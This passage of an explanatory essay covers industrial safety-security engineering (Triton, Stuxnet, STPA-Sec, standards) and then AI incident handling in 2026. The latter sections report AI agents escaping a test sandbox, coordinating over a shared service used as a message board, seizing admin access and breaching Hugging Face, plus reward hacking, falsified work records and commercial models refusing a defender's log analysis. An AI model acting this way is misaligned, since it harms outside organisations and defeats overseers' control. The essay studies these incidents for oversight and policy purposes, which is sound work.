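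Schneider disputes parts of this account. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), the company said the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California. Cutting the power had erased their memory, so the laboratory could check only whether they worked. They did, and Schneider sent them back. But E&E News reported that Schneider's specialists had also run tests at the plant.

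On either account, an ordinary equipment check couldn't have found the attack. Sending a suspect part to its manufacturer makes sense if the part is worn, but here it destroyed the evidence. The shutdown was also a clue because there was no fault to cause it, though engineers had some excuse for missing this because they often see false alarms.

The second shutdown came on 4 August according to E&E News, or 7 August according to Dark Reading. The control room's screens showed nothing unusual. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the shutdown to a failed check of the controllers' code, which made the system stop the process safely. This time engineers looked more widely and found suspicious traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. They called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which part-owned the plant. Gutmanis, who worked with that team, at first couldn't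 rule out an insider. He then found the attack tools on an engineer's workstation.

The malware, which investigators named Triton (or Trisis), had infected six controllers. The attackers had been in the company's network since 2014, according to Rob Lee of the security firm Dragos. Gutmanis said the worst outcome would have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. Nobody was hurt, but each shutdown lasted about a week.

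The fail-safe design worked, but partly because the attackers made a mistake. Investigators believe the attackers wanted to stay hidden in the controllers until they chose to act, and a better-tested program might have passed the check. The attackers could alter only controllers that staff had left in a mode that allows reprogramming, so a simple rule against leaving them in that mode would have protected them.

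### Who was responsible?

In October 2018 the security firm FireEye linked the attack to CNIIHM, a Russian state research institute in Moscow. FireEye's evidence included an internet address registered to the institute, but the firm said it had no specific proof that the institute had written the Triton malware.

In October 2020 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (2020) imposed sanctions on the institute for undermining cybersecurity on behalf of the Russian government. According to Chemistry World, the Treasury said the institute had built customised tools that made the attack possible.

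In March 2022 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute (US Justice Department, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide*). They blame him and his co-conspirators for both emergency shutdowns, so they now treat the June "malfunction" as part of the attack. Lawfare's *Justice Department Charges Four Russian Nationals for Global Hacking Campaign* quotes the indictment's allegation that the conspirators' techniques could enable "future physical damage with potentially catastrophic effects". No court has tested these claims at trial.

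### Are safety and security one control problem?

Nancy Leveson, who developed the accident model STAMP, argues in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book that safety and security are "two sides of the same coin". Both aim to prevent losses, and an explosion does the same damage whether it is accidental or deliberate. She therefore wants engineers to identify what a system must never do and make sure it can't do it.

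Leveson's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and was discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. In her analysis, the hazard was a centrifuge spinning too fast, and the dangerous action was a command to speed up when it was already at maximum speed. A controller might give that command because of a software error, an operator's mistake or an attacker's false reading. A mechanical speed limiter would work in every case. An analogue gauge might also work, because it would show operators the true speed.

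The argument is persuasive for a mechanical limiter, because a remote hacker can't reach it. But many modern limiters are computers. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers targeted the safety controllers that enforced limits on pressure and temperature. A software limiter that is adequate against an operator's mistake may be useless against someone who can rewrite it.

Attackers can also falsify the readings that operators rely on. Stuxnet recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while it changed the centrifuges' speed. A gauge wired directly to the machine would have shown the actual speed, but this would have helped only if someone checked the gauge and believed it over the screens.

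A maximum speed also blocks only one kind of attack. Besides speeding up the centrifuges, Stuxnet slowed them almost to a stop, and the security researcher Ralph Langner found that an earlier version had interfered with the system protecting them from high pressure. Leveson's method can treat each as another hazard with its own limit, but an attacker may look for a hazard that the engineers missed.

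Leveson is right that engineers can decide what must never happen without knowing who might cause it, but her claim that the best controls are the same for accidents and attacks is too strong. Intent and the attacker's access both affect which controls are enough, since an insider with a spanner could remove the mechanical limiter too.

In *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, Nourian and Madnick (2015) applied Nancy Leveson's approach to system safety to Stuxnet and concluded that designers could have dealt with the weaknesses it exploited. The researchers already knew how the attack had worked, so their analysis is weak evidence that designers would have found those weaknesses beforehand.

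Clements and StJohn-Green support designing for safety and security together but warn against letting safety absorb security. Security staff have to think like adversaries and follow what hackers are doing in other industries. They may also need to change a system within hours, while safety reviews usually follow a fixed schedule. Safety analysts generally assume the system stays as its designers documented it, but an attacker may start by changing it.

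### A worked example: an aircraft's automatic brakes

Co-engineering means analysing accidents and attacks together while designing a system. One method is STPA-Sec, which adds attackers to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis based on STAMP. Leveson's chapter applies the combined approach to an airliner's automatic brakes, which pilots can set before landing so that braking starts after touchdown.

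1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent. Here these are deaths, injuries and damage to the aircraft.
2. They list the hazards that could lead to those losses. One is that the aircraft slows down too little after landing.
3. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The pilots set the brake controller, the controller commands the hydraulics, and sensors report the wheels' speed. The pilots can also command the hydraulics directly.
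4. They look for unsafe control actions. A command can be dangerous if it is missing, if the controller gives it at the wrong time, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. In this case, the controller fails to brake after touchdown although the pilots have set it.
5. They ask how that could happen, first without an attacker and then with one.

| What goes wrong | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
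|---|---|---|
| The controller registers the aircraft as still in the air | The wheels slide on a wet runway instead of turning | Somebody falsifies the wheel speed |
| The wheel speed arrives late | The software takes too long to filter the signal | Somebody overloads the connection |
| The wheel speed doesn't arrive | The sensor fails | Somebody cuts the sensor's power |
| The controller sends the command but the brakes don't respond | An earlier command left them in another mode | Somebody sends a false command to change the mode |

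A case similar to the one in the first row occurred in Warsaw in September 1993. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in rain and wind, and its systems didn't register the touchdown properly, so the spoilers and reverse thrust came on about nine seconds late. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died, although every component had worked as designed.

Some remedies help with both columns. If the pilots get a clear warning and can brake with the pedals, they can deal with most of the failures in either. Other remedies help with only one column. A second sensor of a different make protects against a sensor failure, but not against an attacker on a cable that both sensors use. The controller could reject any message without a valid digital signature, which would stop many false readings but wouldn't help on a wet runway. It would also create a new hazard, because a fault in the signature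 check could make the controller reject true readings.

Adding the attacker at the last step saves work, because analysts don't have to repeat the first four steps. But it also means the method does little to help them work out what an attacker would do, so they still need somebody who knows how people break into such systems.

### Attack trees and safety cases

An older approach is to join attack trees to fault trees. An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top and the possible ways of achieving it below, connected by the same AND and OR gates that fault trees use. If the attacker's goal is to disable the safety controller, analysts can attach the attack tree to the fault tree wherever the controller's failure appears.

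In the pressure vessel example, the vessel bursts only if the pressure rises and the safety function fails, which happens about once in 2,000 years if the two are independent. An attacker who controls both sets of computers can cause both events at once. At Petro Rabigh the hackers had breached the control system as well as the safety controllers. If such an attack succeeded once every 1,000 years (an invented figure), the yearly chance of a burst would be:

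0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015, or about once in 670 years

Even without knowing the true attack rate, the analyst can say that attacks matter more than faults if they succeed more often than once in 2,000 years, and that separating the two networks would help. A joined tree is easier to add to an existing safety assessment than STPA-Sec is. But it starts from events analysts already know about, so it is more likely to miss accidents in which every part works, such as the one in Warsaw.

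The third approach starts from the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) use the slogan "if it's not secure, it's not safe" and examine how security might affect an existing safety case.

Suppose a plant's safety case claims that a valve will close at 15 bar, and the evidence is 500 successful tests of the controller's program. An assessor who considers security would ask whether the program in the plant is still the one the engineers tested. After an attack like Triton, it isn't, so the 500 tests are evidence about a different program. The plant might need a way to check the program regularly, and the safety case would have to include evidence that the check works.

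Menon and Vidalis give another example. Designers often separate safety-critical software from everything else on a computer so that a fault in a less important program can't affect it. An intruder may be able to break that separation, and any part of the safety case that depends on it then fails.

In a later paper, also called *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues apply the idea to a "smart device", an instrument with its own software. This approach suits industries where a regulator already requires a safety case. It is less useful for discovering new attacks, because it shows where an argument depends on security but not how somebody would break in. A company could reasonably use STPA-Sec during early design and put the results into a safety case later.

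### Do joint methods find more?

Leveson says researchers and companies have compared system-theoretic methods with traditional ones about a hundred times, and that the system-theoretic methods came out ahead every time. But she developed those methods, and her chapter doesn't describe how the comparisons worked or who judged them. A longer list of scenarios is better only if the extra ones are plausible and lead engineers to change something.

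Other results are less one-sided. Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with the traditional failure mode and effects analysis on a car's collision avoidance system. They found almost all the hazard types with both methods. Their study covered only safety. For security, *Data flow based extension of the system theoretic process analysis* reports limitations in STPA-Sec, especially for systems that mainly move data, and proposes an extension.

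Looking for accidents and attacks together probably finds some problems that separate teams would miss, particularly where a security measure creates a hazard. There is much less evidence on the size of the benefit, or on whether plants that use these methods suffer fewer losses. A fair test would give separate and joint teams the same number of hours to examine the same design, with weaknesses planted in it.

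### What the standards require

IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, has required a security risk assessment since its second edition in 2016. Operators must identify threats to the system and design it to withstand them. That edition came out a year before Triton, but operators of older plants may have had little reason to revisit their designs.

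IEC 61511 leaves most of the method to other documents, mainly the IEC 62443 series on the security of industrial control systems. Under that series, engineers divide a plant into zones, control the connections between them and give each zone a target security level. The levels run from 1, which covers casual or accidental misuse, to 4, which covers attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources and strong motivation. They resemble a design basis threat more than a SIL, because they describe an attacker and don't specify a probability. A SIL 3 function can therefore sit in a zone protected only against casual or accidental misuse.

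In aviation, DO-326A sets out a process for showing that an aircraft's systems are secure enough for it to be airworthy. It covers deliberate, unauthorised electronic interference but not physical attacks. Engineers grade each attack by its effect on the aircraft, using the same severity scale as for failures, and assess how hard the attack would be rather than calculating its probability. European rules for large aircraft have included protection against such interference since 2020. The FAA long imposed similar conditions one aircraft type at a time, and in August 2024 it proposed a general rule.

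### Fast patches and slow certificates

Security engineers want to fix a known flaw before attackers use it, but safety engineers want to know that the fix won't break anything. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue in *Security informed safety* that computer-based safety systems have to address cyber threats explicitly. They also say these threats upset the traditional pace of engineering.

Some engineers hope to avoid the conflict by adding security around a certified system without changing it. Clements and StJohn-Green call this attractive but generally unachievable, because even a routine software patch changes the system that the assessors approved. A refinery may also have to wait, sometimes for years, until its next planned shutdown to install and test a change to its safety controllers.

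Each side can point to a case that justified its fears. Triton exploited a flaw in the controllers that their maker hadn't known about. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Pacemakers are one of the few cases with numbers on both sides. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers, which somebody nearby could otherwise have reprogrammed. Based on earlier updates, the maker expected 0.003 per cent of devices to stop working completely. If every patient had accepted the update, that would have meant:

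465,000 × 0.00003 ≈ 14 failed pacemakers

The FDA knew of no patients harmed by hackers. It recommended that patients discuss the pacemaker update with their doctors, and suggested that those who depended entirely on their pacemakers have it done where emergency equipment was available. This was a sensible way to handle the small, known risk of the update and the unknown risk of an attack, but people who live near a refinery can't each make that choice about its safety system.

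Regulators can reduce the delay by deciding in advance which changes need a full review. The FDA already lets medical device makers install most routine security patches without new approval. Designers can also put parts that will need frequent patches, such as remote access software, outside the certified core, though this relies on the separation that Menon and Vidalis warn about. Until a patch is ready, an operator can disconnect the safety system from other networks or lock its controllers against reprogramming. Either measure would have made the attack on Petro Rabigh harder.

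### Attacks and guidance since 2025

Recent attacks have mostly hit ordinary control equipment, which is easier to reach than a safety system. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and water flowed out for about four hours before anyone stopped it. The river could hold far more, so nobody was in danger. The head of Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

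On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. According to CERT Polska, the national response team, they damaged equipment at the farms' grid connections, including some protection relays, which disconnect a circuit when it develops a fault. Operators also lost remote contact with the farms. The damage to the relays had safety implications, but the attack caused no accident and did not interrupt electricity or heat.

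New European aviation rules, known as Part-IS, treat attacks on safety systems as a safety matter. They have applied to aircraft designers and manufacturers since October 2025 and to airlines, maintenance companies and air traffic services since February 2026. Each organisation must report serious incidents and manage the information security risks that could affect flight safety.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in industrial control. The agencies advise operators to keep a human responsible for safety and to make sure a plant can fall back to a safe state if the AI fails. They also say that large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these plants.

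## How did AI developers investigate and disclose their incidents of 2026?

AI developers mostly investigated their own incidents and decided for themselves what to publish. In the best-documented case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it four days before OpenAI found out its own agents were responsible. OpenAI later published a detailed account and let outside researchers study the agents' behavior, but not its own response.

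Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and carry out many steps without a person approving each one. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a "sandbox", an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them.

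Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so the event was an accident if malicious intent distinguishes security incidents from safety incidents. Hugging Face still had to treat it as an attack, because the intruder was using other people's credentials and looking for more. OpenAI's technical report conceded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incident. That may be one reason early warnings didn't reach the right people.

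### The warnings OpenAI missed

The agents were supposed to work separately. In late May an internal team saw one of them using a shared software service as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. The on-call staff traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and the message board, but advised that the test could continue.

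On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and closed the route they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

The managers who led the July response didn't know about the message board, although the on-call staff had come across it eight days earlier. The FAA had a similar problem near Washington, where its staff reviewed close encounters between aircraft one at a time. The quick restart also resembles the one at Petro Rabigh after the plant's first shutdown.

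OpenAI was slightly inconsistent about how much to blame itself. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should have" in the summary it released the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### Who found out, and when

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and were active there until 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, began replacing credentials and told law enforcement. It published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it.

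OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Two days later, an alert revealed agents at work inside OpenAI's network, but this activity at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

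In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion into its systems independently. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing OpenAI had "no malicious intent". It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

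OpenAI's agents exposed others besides Hugging Face. JFrog made the software behind the message board, and the agents also used accounts on four other services.

| Who was exposed | Event | Discovery | Notice from OpenAI | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Intrusion, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's own monitoring | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| JFrog | Agents exploited a flaw in its software from 26 June | OpenAI, 5 July | 6 July | OpenAI named the software on 28 July |
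| Account holders on four other services | Agents used their exposed credentials in July | OpenAI's review | To the services' owners, during the review | 28 July |

OpenAI gave prompt private notice once it understood what had happened. It told JFrog within a day of the discovery and Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. The delay came earlier, before OpenAI understood what its agents were doing. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run had used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion. But if OpenAI had noticed it at the time and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had more than six weeks to prepare for agents that behaved this way.

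AI safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's own investigation. The company first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the models refused. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, just as a cockpit door lock can't distinguish a captain from a hijacker who knows the code. Hugging Face instead used an openly available model on its own computers. OpenAI later admitted the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work.

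### What the August reports covered

OpenAI published few details at first. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face then published a technical post-mortem with contributions from OpenAI. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026) and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

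OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. The company traced the agents' behaviour partly to the test, ExploitGym, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent were among those 198. Agents that couldn't solve a task rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original instead, and received a high reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

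OpenAI also has monitors that read models' written reasoning as they work, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how much warning staff would get in the next incident, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this one.

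METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

METR also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check for cheating, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores. Anyone who accepted OpenAI's explanation might have focused on hiding the answers better,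 which wouldn't have removed the agents' reason for attacking.

### How independent was the outside investigation?

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine, and the agreement limited them to seven questions. The investigation left out questions that an accident investigator would usually start with. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had got, or how good OpenAI's own investigation and remedies were.

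OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and allowed only thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that it had disclosed every removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI did share more than a thousand full records of agents' work, and twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps in their data.

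METR said it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It said this affected its judgement in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB doesn't face this pressure, because companies can't refuse its investigations. OpenAI also wrote the full account itself and had outsiders examine one part of it, which is the reverse of how the NTSB divides work with manufacturers.

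The investigators had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors, and its summaries sometimes reflected the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. METR saw no sign that it was lying but couldn't rule this out. Using a different developer's model might have reduced this risk, though that model could also have made errors.

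OpenAI didn't name the staff who let the June test continue, which is consistent with just culture. But it had no equivalent of the law that keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits. Earlier that week, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had hired its outside security experts to assist its lawyers, a common arrangement in the US that can help keep the experts' work confidential in court. Admitting mistakes was legally risky for OpenAI, so the admissions it did make are fairly credible, but outsiders can't tell what it left out.

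The Decoder reported that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. That would make investigations routine, but developers could still set the terms of those investigations unless a law required them.

### Anthropic, Meta and the Australian Medicare portal

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. OpenAI's announcement came before both and may have prompted other developers to check their records.

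The organisations that Anthropic's models breached needed to know sooner. Either Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the breaches until July, or Anthropic knew earlier and was too slow to disclose them. Similarly, the Australian government heard in September about a June incident involving its Medicare portal. Only the portal's operators could check their systems fully, so the three-month delay is hard to defend unless the developer had just discovered the incident.

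There are probably many smaller cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The participating companies gave METR private information and approved what it could publish. This arrangement resembles the nuclear industry's confidential peer reviews, except that part of the result is public.

### Is a training pause like grounding an aircraft?

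China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash in March 2019, and the FAA followed two days later. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after approving new software and pilot training. The grounding covered every American airline that flew the MAX, including those that had never had a problem with it.

By 23 July, OpenAI had also shut down the known work involving the model that drove most of the attack and others in its family, and had locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

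It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some results over others, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The pause differed from an aircraft grounding mainly in that OpenAI itself decided what to pause and when to resume, and no regulator had to approve its fixes. The pause didn't bind any other developer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR thinks accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, remained available to the public. The public version had safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. METR thought these would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it had no mandate to investigate this. An aviation regulator would have to be satisfied on such a point before the aircraft could fly.

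A grounding is also easier to design, because a parked aircraft can't crash while engineers work on it. An AI developer has to run its models again to find out whether the new safeguards work. OpenAI used smaller training runs for this.

OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts may matter more than the pause. Staff are now expected to stop the activity concerned unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default in June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test. The rule helps only if somebody recognises that an alert is severe.

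### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
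- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth can apply before anybody suffers harm. It is unclear whether it covers the Hugging Face intrusion, which injured nobody. Some agents tried to falsify records of their work, but the investigators found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

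New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Developers send these reports to the state.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. Developers who sign the code have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the cybersecurity category better than anything in California's law, and the five-day deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery, would have fallen on 25 July. However, the main model was an internal prototype, and it is less clear how the code applies to a model that no customer can use.

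All three sets of rules are mainly ways of informing governments. None of them would have ensured that Hugging Face heard from OpenAI.

### Sharing, bug bounties and public databases

Developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. This could include near misses, but the public doesn't see what they share.

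Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI's original programme, which began in 2023, covered ordinary software flaws but not "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous subjects. Bounties let researchers report flaws before they cause harm, but do little about incidents during a developer's own tests.

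Coordinated vulnerability disclosure can work for AI models too. In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it reveal text from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI in August and published in November, after waiting 90 days. But a developer may have to retrain a model to remove such a weakness completely, and the same trick may work on competitors' models. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a standard report for AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected developer.

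Public databases have the broadest definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near harms that involve an AI system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separately tracks incidents and "hazards", its term for events that could plausibly lead to harm.

| Channel | What counts | Near misses | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Only some cases of deception | State officials, with anonymised yearly summaries for the public from 2027 |
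| RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | State officials |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm, disruption or cybersecurity breach | Only as background to a serious incident | EU AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, threats and capabilities of concern | Can qualify | Member companies |
| Bug bounties | Flaws that the developer's rules cover | Yes | The developer |
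| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Yes | Everyone |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | Yes | Everyone |

Both databases depend heavily on press coverage. They could record the Hugging Face intrusion once the company announced it in July, but not the message board that an OpenAI team had seen in May.

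## Do AI developers set risk limits and test models like safety engineers or like defenders?

AI developers set limits more as defenders do. Their policies require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain capabilities, rather than limiting how often an accident may happen. They test models both by averaging scores on fixed questions and by having red teams search for ways past the safeguards. Developers have also begun to borrow safety cases and outside audits from safety engineering, but they mostly decide for themselves how much risk may remain. They resemble software start-ups in that respect and in their habit of releasing products quickly and fixing them later.

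### Limits based on what a model can do

In 2023, METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, in which a developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the model would then need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its policy "critical capability levels".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

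| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
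| AI self-improvement | Is worth a mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

A model rated High needs safeguards against severe harm before release. One rated Critical needs them during development too.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built a second test from 20 newer ones in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

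OpenAI released Astra two days later, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work. In November it gave a small group of vetted customers a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical, but only if it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It doesn't specify how low the probability of such harm must be.

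OpenAI's thresholds are much closer to a design basis threat than to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. The biological thresholds describe the attacker as a novice or an expert. But a design basis threat specifies which attackers the guards must defeat, whereas OpenAI's thresholds mainly determine when a model needs safeguards. OpenAI decides separately for each release how strong those safeguards must be. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

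### When a model gets close to the line

Anthropic has two weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026, it decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The decision was easier in July for Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, which Anthropic treated as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

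The definition of CB-2 had changed by then. It originally described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the later wording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic described this as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording appears harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it as its models were approaching the threshold, although a vague threshold does need clarifying. The NRC has to publish a proposal and take comments before it changes its limits.

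Outsiders also have trouble checking the result. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive tests. These tests are slow, which is a problem for a company that releases a new model every few weeks. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May.

### Could developers use a number instead?

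A limit on accident frequency would require an estimate like this one:

attacks per year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share of those who succeed

Suppose 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with a biological weapon, one in 1,000 gets past the safeguards, and one in 100 of those can carry out an attack. That gives 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. Red-teaming gives some information about how many people would get past the safeguards, but nobody has reliable figures for how many would try or how many of those who got help could carry out an attack. If both of those unknown figures were ten times higher, the estimate would be one attack a year.

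In 2024, Leonie Koessler and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested a compromise. Developers would state how much risk is too much and use that figure to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the thresholds when making decisions. Aircraft regulators similarly derived a limit for each failure condition from an accident rate. The AI figure would be far less certain, but stating it would at least let outsiders argue about whether a threshold was set at the right level.

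On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are good enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

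Perplexity is easy to measure, but a limit on it would cap capability rather than risk. Better tools or further reinforcement learning can make a model more dangerous without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the national law OpenAI wants would also be "capability-based".

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

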